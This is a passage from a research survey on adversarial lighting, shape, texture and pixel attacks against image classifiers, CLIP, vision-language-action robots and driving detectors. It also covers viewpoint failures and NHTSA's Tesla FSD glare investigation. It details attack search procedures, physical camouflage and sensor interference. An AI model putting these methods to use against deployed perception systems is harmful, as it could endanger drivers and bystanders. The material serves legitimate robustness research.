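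Attackers who changed shape also had far more parameters than those who changed light. Liu and colleagues refined their meshes to more than 10,000 vertices to give the attack more freedom. A closed mesh of that size has about 20,000 triangles. If half of them face the camera and each can become lighter or darker independently, the attacker controls about 10,000 directions in the image. By the square-root law for random subspaces, the change needed in a 224-by-224 image would then be only about four times as large as in a pixel attack. For the 27 directions of coloured light on a matte convex object, the factor would be about 75. The dimensional argument therefore predicts the high success with fine meshes, while success with light depends more on being allowed to make large changes.

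Liu and colleagues tested 5,000 adversarial images they had made for the ResNet on other networks to see whether the attacks carry over. The table gives the share that fooled each network.

| Network | Altered lighting | Altered shape |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 81.2% | 70.3% |
| SqueezeNet | 78.6% | 71.1% |
| VGG | 65.0% | 58.9% |
| DenseNet | 43.5% | 40.1% |

Lighting attacks transferred slightly better than shape attacks in every case. However, the team had chosen scenes that the ResNet classified correctly before the attack. If the other networks, especially the weaker AlexNet, already misclassified some of those scenes, part of each transfer rate reflects ordinary mistakes.

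The difference between lighting and shape attacks was much larger when the viewpoint changed. Liu and colleagues took 500 correctly classified views of an object, optimised the lighting or shape on a few of them, and tested the result on the rest. When they optimised on one view, adversarial lighting fooled the classifier in 29.4% of the other views and adversarial shape in 0.6%. With five views, the figures were 64.2% and 3.6%.

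A likely reason is that a shape attack adjusts the shading of thousands of individual triangles to suit one picture. From another angle, many of those triangles are hidden and the rest land on different pixels. A lighting attack can adjust only a few broad patterns, so its result is less specific to one view. This limited freedom makes adversarial light harder to find but may also make it more reliable once found. The advantage has a limit, since adversaries were harder to find in the three-parameter daylight model.

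Altered shapes can succeed from new angles more than 3.6% of the time. Xiao and colleagues reached 28% to 67% after five views, even though they required a particular wrong label. They tested narrower ranges of angle and set no hard limit on how far the surface could move, which probably explains much of the difference.

Liu and colleagues compare their attacks with direct changes to pixels, matched by maximum pixel change, but only in example images. They show changes of 0.12, 0.53 and 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 31, 135 and 209 levels. At the larger sizes, the direct pixel changes look like heavy noise, while the altered lighting and geometry still look like a plausible scene. The images show that a large pixel change can look natural, but they don't measure which attack is stronger, because a pixel attacker rarely needs such large changes. Zeng and colleagues' pixel attack succeeded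 almost every time with changes capped at 18 levels, which is below the smallest size shown here.

### Relighting photographs for vision-language models

Recent lighting attacks target vision-language models, many of which are based on CLIP. CLIP scores how well a picture matches each caption in a list. When the captions name objects, the highest-scoring caption serves as the classification.

*When Lighting Deceives* presents the Illumination Transformation Attack, which describes the lighting with 12 numbers. Each of three lights has two numbers for its position in the image, one for brightness and one for radius. Each light fades outwards along a bell curve, and the sum of the three guides IC-Light, a generative model that redraws a photograph under new lighting. The attack searches for lights that lower the probability of the true label, trying 20 settings in each of up to 200 rounds.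 It does not cap pixel change, but its loss includes a mild penalty on LPIPS, which measures how different two images look by comparing the activations they produce in a neural network.

*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* uses a coloured triangle of light with nine parameters: the centre and radius of a circle, three angles that place the triangle's corners on the circle, and three colour values. Its genetic search keeps 50 candidates for up to 200 generations. Both teams tested the same 300 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, with 80 possible labels. The table gives the accuracy of four versions of CLIP.

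| Network | No attack | Three random lights | Three optimised lights | Optimised triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 71% | 46% | 29% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 81% | 64% | 23% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 93% | 84% | 36% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 67% | 51% | 11% |

Random lights alone produce between 36% and 62% of the fall that the optimised lights achieve, so a large part of the result comes from a general weakness under relighting rather than from the adversarial search. Some of the fall may not be due to lighting at all, because IC-Light redraws the whole picture and can introduce errors of its own. Redrawing each photograph under its original lighting would have shown how many.

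Two lights produced a higher success rate than three, although three have more parameters. An attacker can't switch off the third light, because its brightness must stay between half and full strength, and a penalty in the loss keeps the lights apart.

The triangle is more effective, but it resembles a tinted patch more than a change in a room's lighting. The team sets its opacity to 0.5 and limits its radius to a fifth of the image's shorter side, so it covers at most about 5% of a square image. If the colours blend in the usual way, a pixel value can move by up to 127 levels, about seven times the cap that Zeng and colleagues used. A blended triangle can also darken the picture, which a lamp can't do. The team does project its triangles with a flashlight and coloured plastic, but this limits its search to the colours of the available plastic sheets.

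The limits on opacity and size affect these results as much as a pixel cap would. Success was low at opacities below 0.3, much higher at 0.5, and close to its maximum by 0.7. A larger triangle also worked better, but the team rejected the largest size because it began to look like an obstruction.

Both teams then tested captioning and question-answering models on images they had optimised against CLIP. LLaVA-1.6 answered 64% of questions correctly on the original photographs, 50% with random lights, 43% with optimised lights and 26% with the triangle, as graded by GPT-4. The question-answering models had at most 7 billion parameters and are much less capable than the leading systems of 2026, so those systems may not show drops of the same size.

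In *Light as Deception*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested more directly how much the number of parameters matters. Their attack also uses IC-Light, which takes its lighting from a reference image. Here, that image is a gradual blend between two colours. In the first stage, the attacker adjusts only the two colours and the balance between them, which takes seven numbers. In the second stage, the attacker can change every pixel of the reference image. The attack targets BLIP-2, a model that writes captions, and the CIDEr score measures how closely those captions match ones written by people.

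| What the attacker optimises | CIDEr score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.330 |
| Two colours and their balance | 1.136 |
| The whole reference image | 0.868 |
| Both, in sequence | 0.811 |

Controlling the whole reference image lowered the score more than twice as much as controlling the seven numbers. Part of that advantage comes from a stronger search, because the second stage combines gradients from five resized copies of the image. With only one copy, the full attack lowered the score to 0.954, still about twice the drop from controlling the seven numbers. Extra freedom therefore seems to help a lighting attack even when the relighting model stays the same. However, an arbitrary reference image may not correspond to any arrangement of lamps that someone could set up.

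None of the three teams reports a comparison with a standard pixel attack. Two compare their methods only with other attacks based on light or shadow, and Yang and colleagues compare theirs with six attacks that edit colour or brightness.

### How people see the same pixel change

A pixel budget would limit scene and pixel attacks fairly if equal pixel changes were equally visible. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested whether they are by having people increase a change to a photograph until they could just notice it. Of the 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks.

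In a photograph of a macaw, the typical participant noticed adversarial noise when its L2 norm reached about 1,049, but noticed a uniform shift in every colour value only at about 4,402. These thresholds correspond to a perceptibility $p$ of 0.014 and 0.058, or about 2 and 8.5 levels per colour value. A budget just small enough to hide the noise would therefore forbid many changes to the whole image that people can't see.

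In the capped experiment, the average successful lighting attack on ResNet-34 had a $p$ of 29, which lies between these thresholds. It changed the image 5.7 times as much as the pixel attack did. If the ratio between the thresholds, 4.2, also applied to lighting, the lighting attack would be about 1.4 times as visible as the pixel attack. This estimate is rough because it comes from one photograph, and because the even change in the experiment raised dark values and lowered bright ones, which reduces contrast and doesn't imitate a lamp.

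Where a change falls also affects whether people notice it. In a photograph of a cat, people noticed a change to 288 red values at 37 levels when the changed values surrounded the eyes, but not until 62 levels when they were scattered. Sen and colleagues conclude that no pixel norm matches what people notice. They also found that half of 27 widely cited papers using such norms did so because earlier papers had.

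Pixel measures can overstate or understate how much a change affects what people see. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation produces a large pixel change that people hardly notice, while removing a few important edges can change what people perceive with only a small pixel change.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that researchers who study a set of rules for its security value should name at least one realistic situation in which an attacker would face them. A cap on pixel changes makes sense when an attacker submits a file that must look like a known original, but an attacker who moves a lamp doesn't have to match an original image. A limit of 0.1 on a lighting coefficient also needs a justification. Liu and colleagues show that their parameters correspond to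 real phenomena, but this doesn't explain why an attacker would have to stop at 0.1.

A perceptual measure such as LPIPS could be a better common limit. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) asked people how visible seven types of attack were, including noise, small distortions and recolouring. LPIPS agreed well with people's judgements across all seven. Researchers could therefore give a pixel attack and a lighting attack the same LPIPS limit, but they would still need to check that LPIPS works for shadows and highlights.

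### Whether a person would still give the original answer

Whether people notice a change is the wrong test for attacks that are allowed to be visible. Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish changes that people can't see from a broader class in which people can see the change but still disagree with the classifier. A relit photograph belongs to the broader class only if a person still gives the original answer. If the light is so poor that the person can't tell a cup from a bowl, the network's mistake isn't evidence of a weakness specific to the network.

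The experiment on meshes passes this test, though it offered only two choices. The evidence for the lighting attacks is much weaker. *When Lighting Deceives* reports that GPT-4o rated the original photographs 3.65 for naturalness on a four-point scale and the attacked ones about 2.1. These ratings don't show whether a person would still recognise the object.

Yang and colleagues use NIQE, an automatic measure of image quality in which lower scores are better. In their main captioning test against BLIP-2, the attacked images scored better than the originals (8.35 against 9.52), so NIQE can hardly establish that the attack preserved what people see. The attack also takes its initial colours from ChatGPT, using a prompt that requests a combination that will "effectively obscure the details in the image" and permits black. Some of the resulting errors could simply reflect missing information.

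The triangle of light raises the same concern for questions about small details. After the attack, a model that had correctly read a clock as 12:43 gave 3:00, and in another example it counted about 100 bears instead of three. The bear count is clearly wrong whatever the triangle covers, but a translucent patch over the clock's hands could mislead a person too. Asking people the same questions about the attacked pictures would show which ones mislead only the model.

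### How much of the gap comes from the budget

The pixel budget explains very little of the gap in success rates for shape attacks. Attacks on normals already succeeded often under the cap, which rarely limited them. Xiao and colleagues' mesh attacks reached almost 100% success without a cap, but they also had about 42 times as many steps. Finely divided surfaces give an attacker enough local control to succeed under either kind of limit.

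For lighting, the pixel budget probably explains most of the difference in measured visibility, because pixel measures overstate how visible broad changes are to people. It explains less of the difference in success, because the budget seldom affected lighting attacks either. Most of those attacks must have failed because the step size was small and the parameters had limited effect.

The newer experiments also indicate that an attack's success depends on the parameters it controls. Three smooth lights left CLIP models with 46% to 84% accuracy even without a pixel cap, and Yang and colleagues roughly doubled the damage by giving the attacker more control over the lighting. But the number of parameters can't be the whole explanation, since a triangle with nine parameters did more harm than three smooth lights with 12. The triangle can put a strong colour and a sharp edge on a chosen part of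 the object, whereas the smooth lights spread their effect.

The budget matters more for parameters, such as camera position, that can produce large but natural changes. In Blender, both kinds of network withstood most small changes to the scene but did badly once Shu and colleagues allowed large ones. The search method changed along with the limits, so it is not known exactly how much of the drop was due to the budget. To measure this, researchers would have to run the same search on the same scenes under a pixel cap, under an LPIPS limit and under limits on the scene parameters. They would also have to run a pixel attack under the first two limits and have people label every image that fools the network.

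## Failures under ordinary viewpoints and lighting

Camera position and lighting also change without an attacker. Cars turn, the sun gets lower, and people photograph things from odd angles. If changes like these can make a network fail, it will sometimes fail by accident.

### Poses that photographs rarely show

In an early count of such failures, Alcorn and colleagues rendered 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a fire truck, in random positions and orientations. The Inception-v3 classifier correctly classified 83% of renderings from common viewpoints, but only 3.09% of the random poses for the median object. Rotating a correctly classified object by 8 to 10 degrees about one axis was typically enough to cause an error.

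These poses include upside-down buses and objects very close to the camera. Alcorn and colleagues write that people can still recognise many of the misclassified objects, and they consider classifying an object from an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task. AlexNet also misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong with high confidence, but this is barely above its 99.67% error rate on random poses of the same objects. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different set of photographs, failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong, which is a more informative result.

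Lighting seemed to matter little. For the median object, accuracy differed by at most 2.29 percentage points between bright, medium and dark settings. But accuracy was already near 3%, so it had little room to fall.

### Errors inside the training distribution

The networks that Alcorn and colleagues tested were trained on photographs, which seldom show a bus on its roof, so unfamiliarity could explain most of the errors. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, removed that explanation by rendering the training images themselves. An *in-distribution adversarial example* is an input that fools the network although it comes from the same range of conditions as the training data. Researchers can set that range when they render the images, but they can't determine exactly where it ends for photographs from the internet.

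The team rendered 40 ShapeNet models from each of 11 categories, each under 1,000 random combinations of camera and lighting, for roughly 0.5 million images. Every object had the same plain material and background, so only the camera and the lights varied. Ten numbers describe the camera: three each for its position, the point it looks at and its upward direction, and one for its angle of view. Each scene has one to four lamps, each described by 11 numbers for its size, position, aim and colour.

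The team drew these settings evenly from fixed ranges, so the training data had no preferred viewpoint. The ranges included cameras at any tilt, even upside down, and lamps of any colour. "In-distribution" here therefore means familiar to the network, but many of the scenes would look strange in daily life.

Madan and colleagues then looked for errors close to images that the network classified correctly. Their method, CMA-Search, uses CMA-ES, the same evolutionary optimiser as some of the deliberate lighting attacks. For the camera, it works as follows:

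1. Render a new scene from the training ranges and check that the network labels it correctly. The scene's ten camera numbers become the centre of a normal distribution, which at first spreads equally in every direction.
2. Draw a batch of candidate cameras from this distribution and render the scene from each, leaving the lights alone.
3. Run the network on every rendering. If it mislabels one, stop and return that camera.
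4. Otherwise, rank the candidates by the probability that the network gives to the true label. The lowest probability is best.
5. Move the centre towards the best candidates, stretch the distribution in the directions where they lie, and go back to step 2. Give up after 15 rounds.

The lighting search does the same with the lamps' parameters and a fixed camera. Madan and colleagues confine both searches to the training ranges. They describe no limit on the distance from the starting scene, so the distances in the table come from the search itself. They first tried gradients from a differentiable renderer but had difficulty finding errors with so few parameters. The same problem occurred in earlier work with gradient searches over rotations and shifts.

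The table shows each network's accuracy on its training objects, the share of correctly classified images from which the search found an error, and the average distance to that error as a percentage of the parameter range.

| Network | Accuracy | Camera: errors found | Camera: distance | Lighting: errors found | Lighting: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
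| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% | 5.36% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 7.03% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% | 6.72% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 1.27% | 51% | 4.54% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 1.22% | 55% | 4.49% |

Each rate comes from ten rounds of 20 starting images. If those were 200 different images, the sampling error is about five to seven percentage points either way.

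For every network, changing the lighting produced fewer errors than moving the camera, and the errors took larger changes to produce. This can't be because lighting had fewer parameters, since even a single lamp has 11 and the camera has ten. The result partly agrees with the budgeted experiments of Zeng and colleagues, where lighting was also a weak way to fool a network. The two networks designed to tolerate small shifts of a flat image still failed often when the camera moved in three dimensions.

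The visual effect of a 1.83% change depends on the camera's distance from the centre of the scene, which ranges from 0.5 to 8 units. If the percentage refers to the full 16 units from one side of the scene to the other, 1.83% is about 0.3 units. Moving the camera sideways by that much turns the view by about 4 degrees at a distance of 4 units, and by about 30 degrees at 0.5 units.

These rates are much higher than those Zeng and colleagues got in Blender, but the task was easier. Madan and colleagues started from randomly chosen images that were classified correctly, not the most confidently classified ones, and they didn't penalise pixel changes, which are large whenever an object moves across the frame.

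### How many of these are ordinary mistakes

The main objection is that these networks weren't very accurate. ResNet18 misclassified a quarter of ordinary test images, and the vision transformer misclassified 42%. With that many errors spread through the range of scenes, some will be close to almost any correctly classified image, and a search will find them without exploiting any special weakness.

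The table supports this objection. The three transformers have the lowest accuracy and the highest error rates under both searches, and their errors are the closest. The anti-aliased network has the highest accuracy and the lowest error rate under camera changes.

A rough calculation suggests that random sampling might often find errors without CMA-Search. Madan and colleagues don't state how many candidates they drew per round, but with ten, a search would examine up to 150 images. If errors fell independently and 0.8% of the images near a correctly classified one were misclassified, 150 random samples would include an error 70% of the time. A local error rate of 0.8% would be unremarkable for a network that gets 25% of all images wrong. Comparing CMA-Search with random sampling over the same distances would have tested this, but Madan and colleagues don't report that comparison for the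 rendered images. They also don't report testing whether people could still name the objects.

Every search starts from a correctly classified image, so the rates don't simply count mistakes the network was already making. Accuracy was similar on 3D models that the networks had never seen, so the errors don't come from memorising particular objects. The researchers also plotted the camera settings of misclassified images and found no clear pattern, whereas people have particular trouble with upside-down objects and unusual views. The errors therefore don't all come from a few obviously hard viewpoints, but a generally weak network would also be expected to make errors spread evenly across camera settings.

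The strongest evidence comes from a separate experiment on artificial data, where the networks were more than 99% accurate. Each data point is a list of $N$ numbers, where $N$ is the number of dimensions. The numbers all lie between −10 and 10 in one class and between 20 and 40 in the other, so any one of them is enough to tell the classes apart. Even so, until the training set became very large, CMA-Search found a misclassified example within the correct range from nearly every starting point. Networks needed almost 100 times as many training points to become robust at 100 dimensions as at 20, and at 500 dimensions, 10 million points weren't enough. Adding 20,000 of the misclassified examples to a training set of 100,000 points at 100 dimensions made no difference.

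High accuracy, then, doesn't rule out in-distribution errors. Madan and colleagues attribute these errors to the boundary between the classes. In many dimensions, random training points hardly ever fall in the parts of a class's range closest to the other class, so they do little to determine where the network puts the boundary. With 100 dimensions, the average coordinate of a point in the first class has a standard deviation of only 0.58. A point near the corner that faces the second class has an average close to 10, about 17 standard deviations from the centre. That corner is inside the training distribution, but practically no training or test point will land there.

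This explanation doesn't carry over easily to the rendered objects. Errors on the artificial data are so rare that random testing misses them, whereas random testing on the rendered images finds them 18% to 42% of the time, depending on the network. Madan and colleagues regard the images as evidence for the same theory, but acknowledge that they couldn't plot the boundary as they had for the artificial data, because the border between two kinds of object is hard to define.

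At least on the artificial data, chance in training can also make two networks with the same design, training data and test accuracy differ greatly in how many nearby errors they have. The team trained new copies of one robust network, originally trained on 100,000 points at 20 dimensions. The search found errors from 8% of starting points when the training data was newly sampled, and from 99% when the data was the same but the random starting weights were different.

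Madan and colleagues also applied the search to ImageNet photographs, using a model that predicts how a photograph would look from a slightly different position. They found small camera movements that fooled both a ResNet18 and CLIP, but they give only examples and no success rate. They left out the blurry pictures the view-predicting model sometimes produced, but they can't be sure that the rest resemble the training data.

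### Newer models under a changed view

More recent tests mostly measure how much performance falls when the view changes, without searching for the worst view. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) examines nine widely used vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2, for viewpoints at which their internal representation of an object becomes unstable. It separates uncommon views from "accidental" ones, such as a painting seen almost edge-on, where its structure disappears. People would also do badly on accidental views, so only failures on uncommon views suggest a weakness that people don't share.

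*PROGRESSLM* (2026) tests a more practical skill, judging from pictures how far a task has progressed. Most of the vision-language models it tested did substantially worse when the demonstration and the new picture came from different viewpoints than when the viewpoint stayed the same, and small and medium-sized models lost the most. Prompting the models to reason about progress in steps helped weak models little. It helped strong models such as GPT-5, since succeeded by newer models, only modestly when the viewpoints differed, and often made them worse when the viewpoints matched.

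The largest drop is in robot control, where vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites results from the LIBERO-Plus benchmark in which camera changes cut these models' success rate from over 90% to below 30%. The models work from flat images with no information about where the camera is, and they tend to overfit to the viewpoints they trained on. The result is therefore closer to the failures on unfamiliar poses that Alcorn and colleagues found than to the in-distribution errors that Madan and colleagues found.

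There is less comparable evidence on lighting, and most of it comes from the random lights used as a baseline for one of the deliberate lighting attacks on CLIP. None of these tests measures how often a correctly classified image has a misclassified one close to it in viewpoint or lighting, so they can't show whether the rates that Madan and colleagues found would be lower for today's much stronger models.

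### Driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Alcorn and colleagues introduce their work with a fatal crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. They speculate that the view may have been unlike anything in the training data. Official records now describe several similar crashes.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only driver-assistance system that requires driver supervision. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024, after four crash reports. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed that evaluation on 18 March 2026, listed nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The same day, NHTSA upgraded the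 case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles and named six more recent incidents to examine.

The suspected defect is in the part of FSD that should detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it. Tesla began developing an update to the warning system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

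The investigation was still open on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The letter describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common conditions. Among other things, NHTSA asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla had until 12 August to answer. By early December, there was no sign of a recall, a published reply or an end to the investigation.

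### What the records can't show about cause

A crash in glare can have several causes. The glare may wash out the camera image so badly that no network could find the car ahead. The car may be visible in the image but the network may miss it, which is the kind of failure that the rendering experiments test. Or the network may detect the car but the software may respond badly. In all three cases, the driver may also fail to step in, and NHTSA notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known they needed to. The public summaries don't distinguish between these causes. The suspected defect concerns the missing warning, whichever failure came first.

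The fatal crash happened in Arizona on 28 November 2023. *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), reports that a Model Y using FSD hit a 71-year-old woman who had left her car to help direct traffic after an earlier accident in which sun glare played a part. Glare affects people as well, and a human driver might have hit her too. Her family has settled its lawsuit with Tesla on undisclosed terms, so no trial will examine the cause.

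We also can't tell from the records how much glare or fog raises the risk. NHTSA selected these crashes because visibility was poor, and nobody has published how many miles FSD drives safely in the same conditions. The count of nine may also be too low, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying crashes consistently. But the July letter's definition of a relevant crash is broad. FSD need only have been engaged at some point during the crash or the 15 seconds before it, and the evidence of poor visibility can be a consumer's allegation.

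Much of the detail isn't public. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that two cars were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, and that Tesla had redacted the reasons from the crash reports. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, raise the same problem with federal records. Neither report links its crashes to poor visibility, so these crashes don't add to the nine.

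Some of the information NHTSA has requested could help identify the cause. The agency wants video of each crash and the distances at which the cameras can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare compared with clear conditions. It also asks whether newer processing of the camera's raw light readings, which Tesla says eliminates the effect of glare, would have improved detection. If so, the sensor had probably recorded useful information that FSD wasn't using. The agency has also requested total mileage by month, driving mode and vehicle model, but not by weather or light, so those figures couldn't be used to calculate a crash rate for driving in glare.

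## Tests on real objects and commercial systems

Crash records rarely isolate the cause of a failure, but experimenters can isolate an attack's effect by photographing the same object with and without it. These tests can show whether pixel attacks still succeed more often than scene attacks when a real camera takes the picture. Nearly all of them use paint, so they are weak evidence about attacks that change shape, material or light.

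### Why a pixel attack may be impossible to carry out

Someone who uploads a photograph to an online service controls the image file, so success rates measured on digital images also hold in practice for that kind of attack. An attacker standing beside a road can interfere with a passing camera only crudely. *AD$^2$* (2026), which studies attacks on self-driving systems, includes two attacks of this kind, neither of which lets the attacker choose the value of each pixel. One disturbs the camera's circuits with electromagnetic signals, which leaves coloured strips in the picture. The other upsets the camera's image stabiliser with sound, which blurs the picture.

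An attacker without access to the image file can print a pattern and place it in the camera's view, but printing and photographing alter the pattern. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), patches inserted into the image file lowered object detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66. The same patches printed as stickers lowered it only to 0.90, a drop less than a quarter as large. On average, 99.34% of a patch's pixels changed colour after printing. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) adds that materials such as paper and silk hold ink differently, and that the camera resamples the scene.

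Resampling especially damages fine noise. If neighbouring dots in a printed pattern are alternately a little lighter and a little darker than the original, the changes cancel out when the camera moves back far enough for four dots to fall on one pixel. The method in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* therefore penalises abrupt colour changes when it designs camouflage for a car. Without the penalty, its success rate fell by 13 to 14 percentage points in simulations that varied the camera's distance and angle but involved no printing.

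Printed noise can still fool a network. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes an attack that reduced a network's accuracy to 0% with printed changes of at most 4 levels out of 255, far fewer than the 18 that Zeng and colleagues allowed. The attack used a straight-through estimator, which skips the printing and photographing steps when computing gradients. Ordinary pixel perturbations lost much of their effect when printed, and even the attack with the estimator raised the network's loss far less than a digital one.

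### Painted objects in simulation and in front of a camera

Four studies measured similar attacks in simulation and on real objects. Lou and colleagues printed their camouflage as stickers for a 1:24 model car, and *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* covered a 1:18 model with printed film. *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changed the surface colours of objects that a robot arm had to pick up and place. *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) 3D-printed objects with new textures and slightly altered shapes.

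| Target | What changed | Measure | In simulation | On real objects | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:24 model car | Albedo | YOLOv3's average precision, before and after the attack | 0.525 to 0.023 | 0.913 to 0.284 | About 1,200 photographs at 20 to 50 cm, in three light levels |
| 1:18 model car | Texture | Share of images in which the detector's confidence fell below 50% | 77% to 82% | 66% to 73% | Varied angles, distances and surroundings; number of photographs not given |
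| Objects handled by a robot | Texture | Share of tasks that failed | 88.1% | 66.8% to 67.6% | 100 trials per task, one colour camera |
| Ten printed objects made for ResNet-101 | Texture and shape | Share of frames given the attacker's chosen label | 89.0% | 76.5% to 91.6% | 200 video frames per object on each of three backgrounds |
| Ten printed objects made for DenseNet-121 | Texture and shape | Same as above | 96.7% | 79.3% to 84.5% | Same as above |

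All of these attacks still worked on real objects, although usually less well. The 1:18-scale car allows the most direct comparison because the measure and the groups of detectors stayed the same. Success fell by 9 to 11 points, which the team attributes to differences between the scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator, and the places where they photographed the car.

The tests in simulation and on photographs of the 1:24 car differed in difficulty. The simulation included fog, darkness and views from directly overhead, and YOLOv3 did poorly in it even on the unpainted car. The photographs were taken from only two camera heights, at distances equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres from a full-sized car. Compared with the unpainted car in each setting, the camouflage reduced the detector's average precision by 96% in simulation and 69% in the photographs.

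Lou and colleagues also printed five rival camouflages, whose ranking on a model car differed from their ranking in simulation. In simulation, GCAC lowered YOLOv3's average precision to 0.121, compared with 0.193 for ACTIVE. (A second table assigns several of the figures to different methods, but GCAC is ahead of ACTIVE there too.) On the model car, ACTIVE did much better, at 0.328 against 0.562 for GCAC. The order reversed because of lighting. GCAC kept a tiny lead in normal light, but YOLOv3's average precision rose to 0.635 for GCAC and only 0.347 for ACTIVE in strong light, and to 0.815 and 0.396 in low light. If lighting can reverse the order of two camouflages, a simulated ranking of attacks as different as paint, shape and light is unlikely to be reliable.

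In the same table, Lou and colleagues' own method leads by slightly less than they report. They name the camouflage RAUCA-E2E, at 0.345, as the best competitor, but ACTIVE's 0.328 is lower, so their 0.284 is ahead by 0.044, not 0.061.

The objects that Huang and colleagues printed are impressive because each had to make a network give one chosen wrong label from nearly every side. They filmed each object for about 20 seconds while circling it with a phone. That gives 2,000 frames per network on each background, but neighbouring frames are almost identical and there were only ten objects, compared with 100 in simulation. Changing only the background changed the success rate on ResNet-101 by 15 percentage points, and on one background the printed objects did better than the simulated average. With so few objects, that may be due to which ones the team happened to print.

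Attacks lose more of their effect when the attacker doesn't know the network. In their supplement, Huang and colleagues report testing the objects they made for ResNet-101 on other classifiers. On VGG-16, the success rate was 58% in simulation but 21% to 31% with the printed objects. Lou and colleagues tested camouflage made for YOLOv3 on two larger detectors in simulation. The camouflage lowered DINO's average precision from 0.90 to 0.74 and GLIP's from 0.94 to 0.67, whereas YOLOv3's fell almost to zero.

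### A patch and a painted object against the same robot

*Tex3D* comes closest to comparing a pixel-like attack with a scene attack on the same targets, which are robots controlled by vision-language-action models. One attack places a flat patch on the input image, and the attacker can set each of the patch's pixels freely. The other changes only the surface colours of the object that the robot handles.

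| Test | Flat patch | Patch optimised over varied conditions | Painted object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, original view | 100% | – | 88.1% |
| Simulation, changed camera angle | 67.4% | – | 80.8% to 88.1% |
| Simulation, rotated object | 63.4% | – | 80.8% to 88.1% |
| Real robot | 40.8% to 50.8% | 49.8% to 56.6% | 66.8% to 67.6% |

The figures are the shares of tasks that failed. The patch caused more failures than the texture in the original simulated view, but fewer in every other test. This reversal already appeared in the simulator when the camera or the object moved, so a changed view is enough to explain it without any loss from printing. A texture stays attached to the object as the view changes, and Chen and colleagues optimised theirs over many views and over the whole of each task.

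This comparison differs somewhat from the one Zeng and colleagues made. A patch covers one region instead of the whole image, and the two attacks didn't share a limit on visible change, although the painted objects had the lower LPIPS, a perceptual measure of image difference. Some of the physical failures may also be ordinary mistakes, because OpenVLA, the model behind the 88.1% figure, failed 24.1% of tasks in simulation without any attack.

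Chen and colleagues showed that an unfamiliar colour alone disrupts the robot much less than the adversarial texture does. On one group of simulated tasks, OpenVLA failed 15.6% of the time with the original objects, 19% to 24% when they were plain green, red, yellow or blue, 25% when they had random noise on them, and 95.8% when they had the adversarial texture.

### What the renderers leave out

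Attackers who design paint patterns on a computer rely on a renderer to predict how they will look. Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025), who developed UNDREAM, explain in *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation* why these predictions are often poor. Photorealistic simulators supply no gradients, so many researchers optimise a pattern outside the simulator and paste it in afterwards. The simulator's lighting and shadows then change how the pattern looks, and the attack can fail before the pattern is printed.

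UNDREAM works around this by alternating between two renderers. Unreal Engine draws the realistic scene, and the network makes its prediction. Mitsuba, a differentiable renderer with a matching copy of the object and camera, then computes how to change the texture, and the new texture goes back into Unreal Engine. In the example scenes, this lowered one network's classification accuracy from 100% to 9.5%, with no limit on how much the texture could change. This result comes from the simulator, so it doesn't show whether the paint would work outdoors.

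*Tex3D* uses a similar pair of renderers and shows that a mismatch between them weakens the attack. The failure rate it caused dropped from 88.1% to 76.8% when the lighting in the two no longer matched, and to 65.8% when the object's position and the camera's view no longer matched. *MetAdv* (2025), a platform for testing driving systems, also combines a differentiable renderer with CARLA's own. Lou and colleagues instead reconstruct the target from photographs. When they didn't separate its paint from the light falling on it, their attack left six detectors with an average precision of 0.126 in simulation, instead of 0.068.

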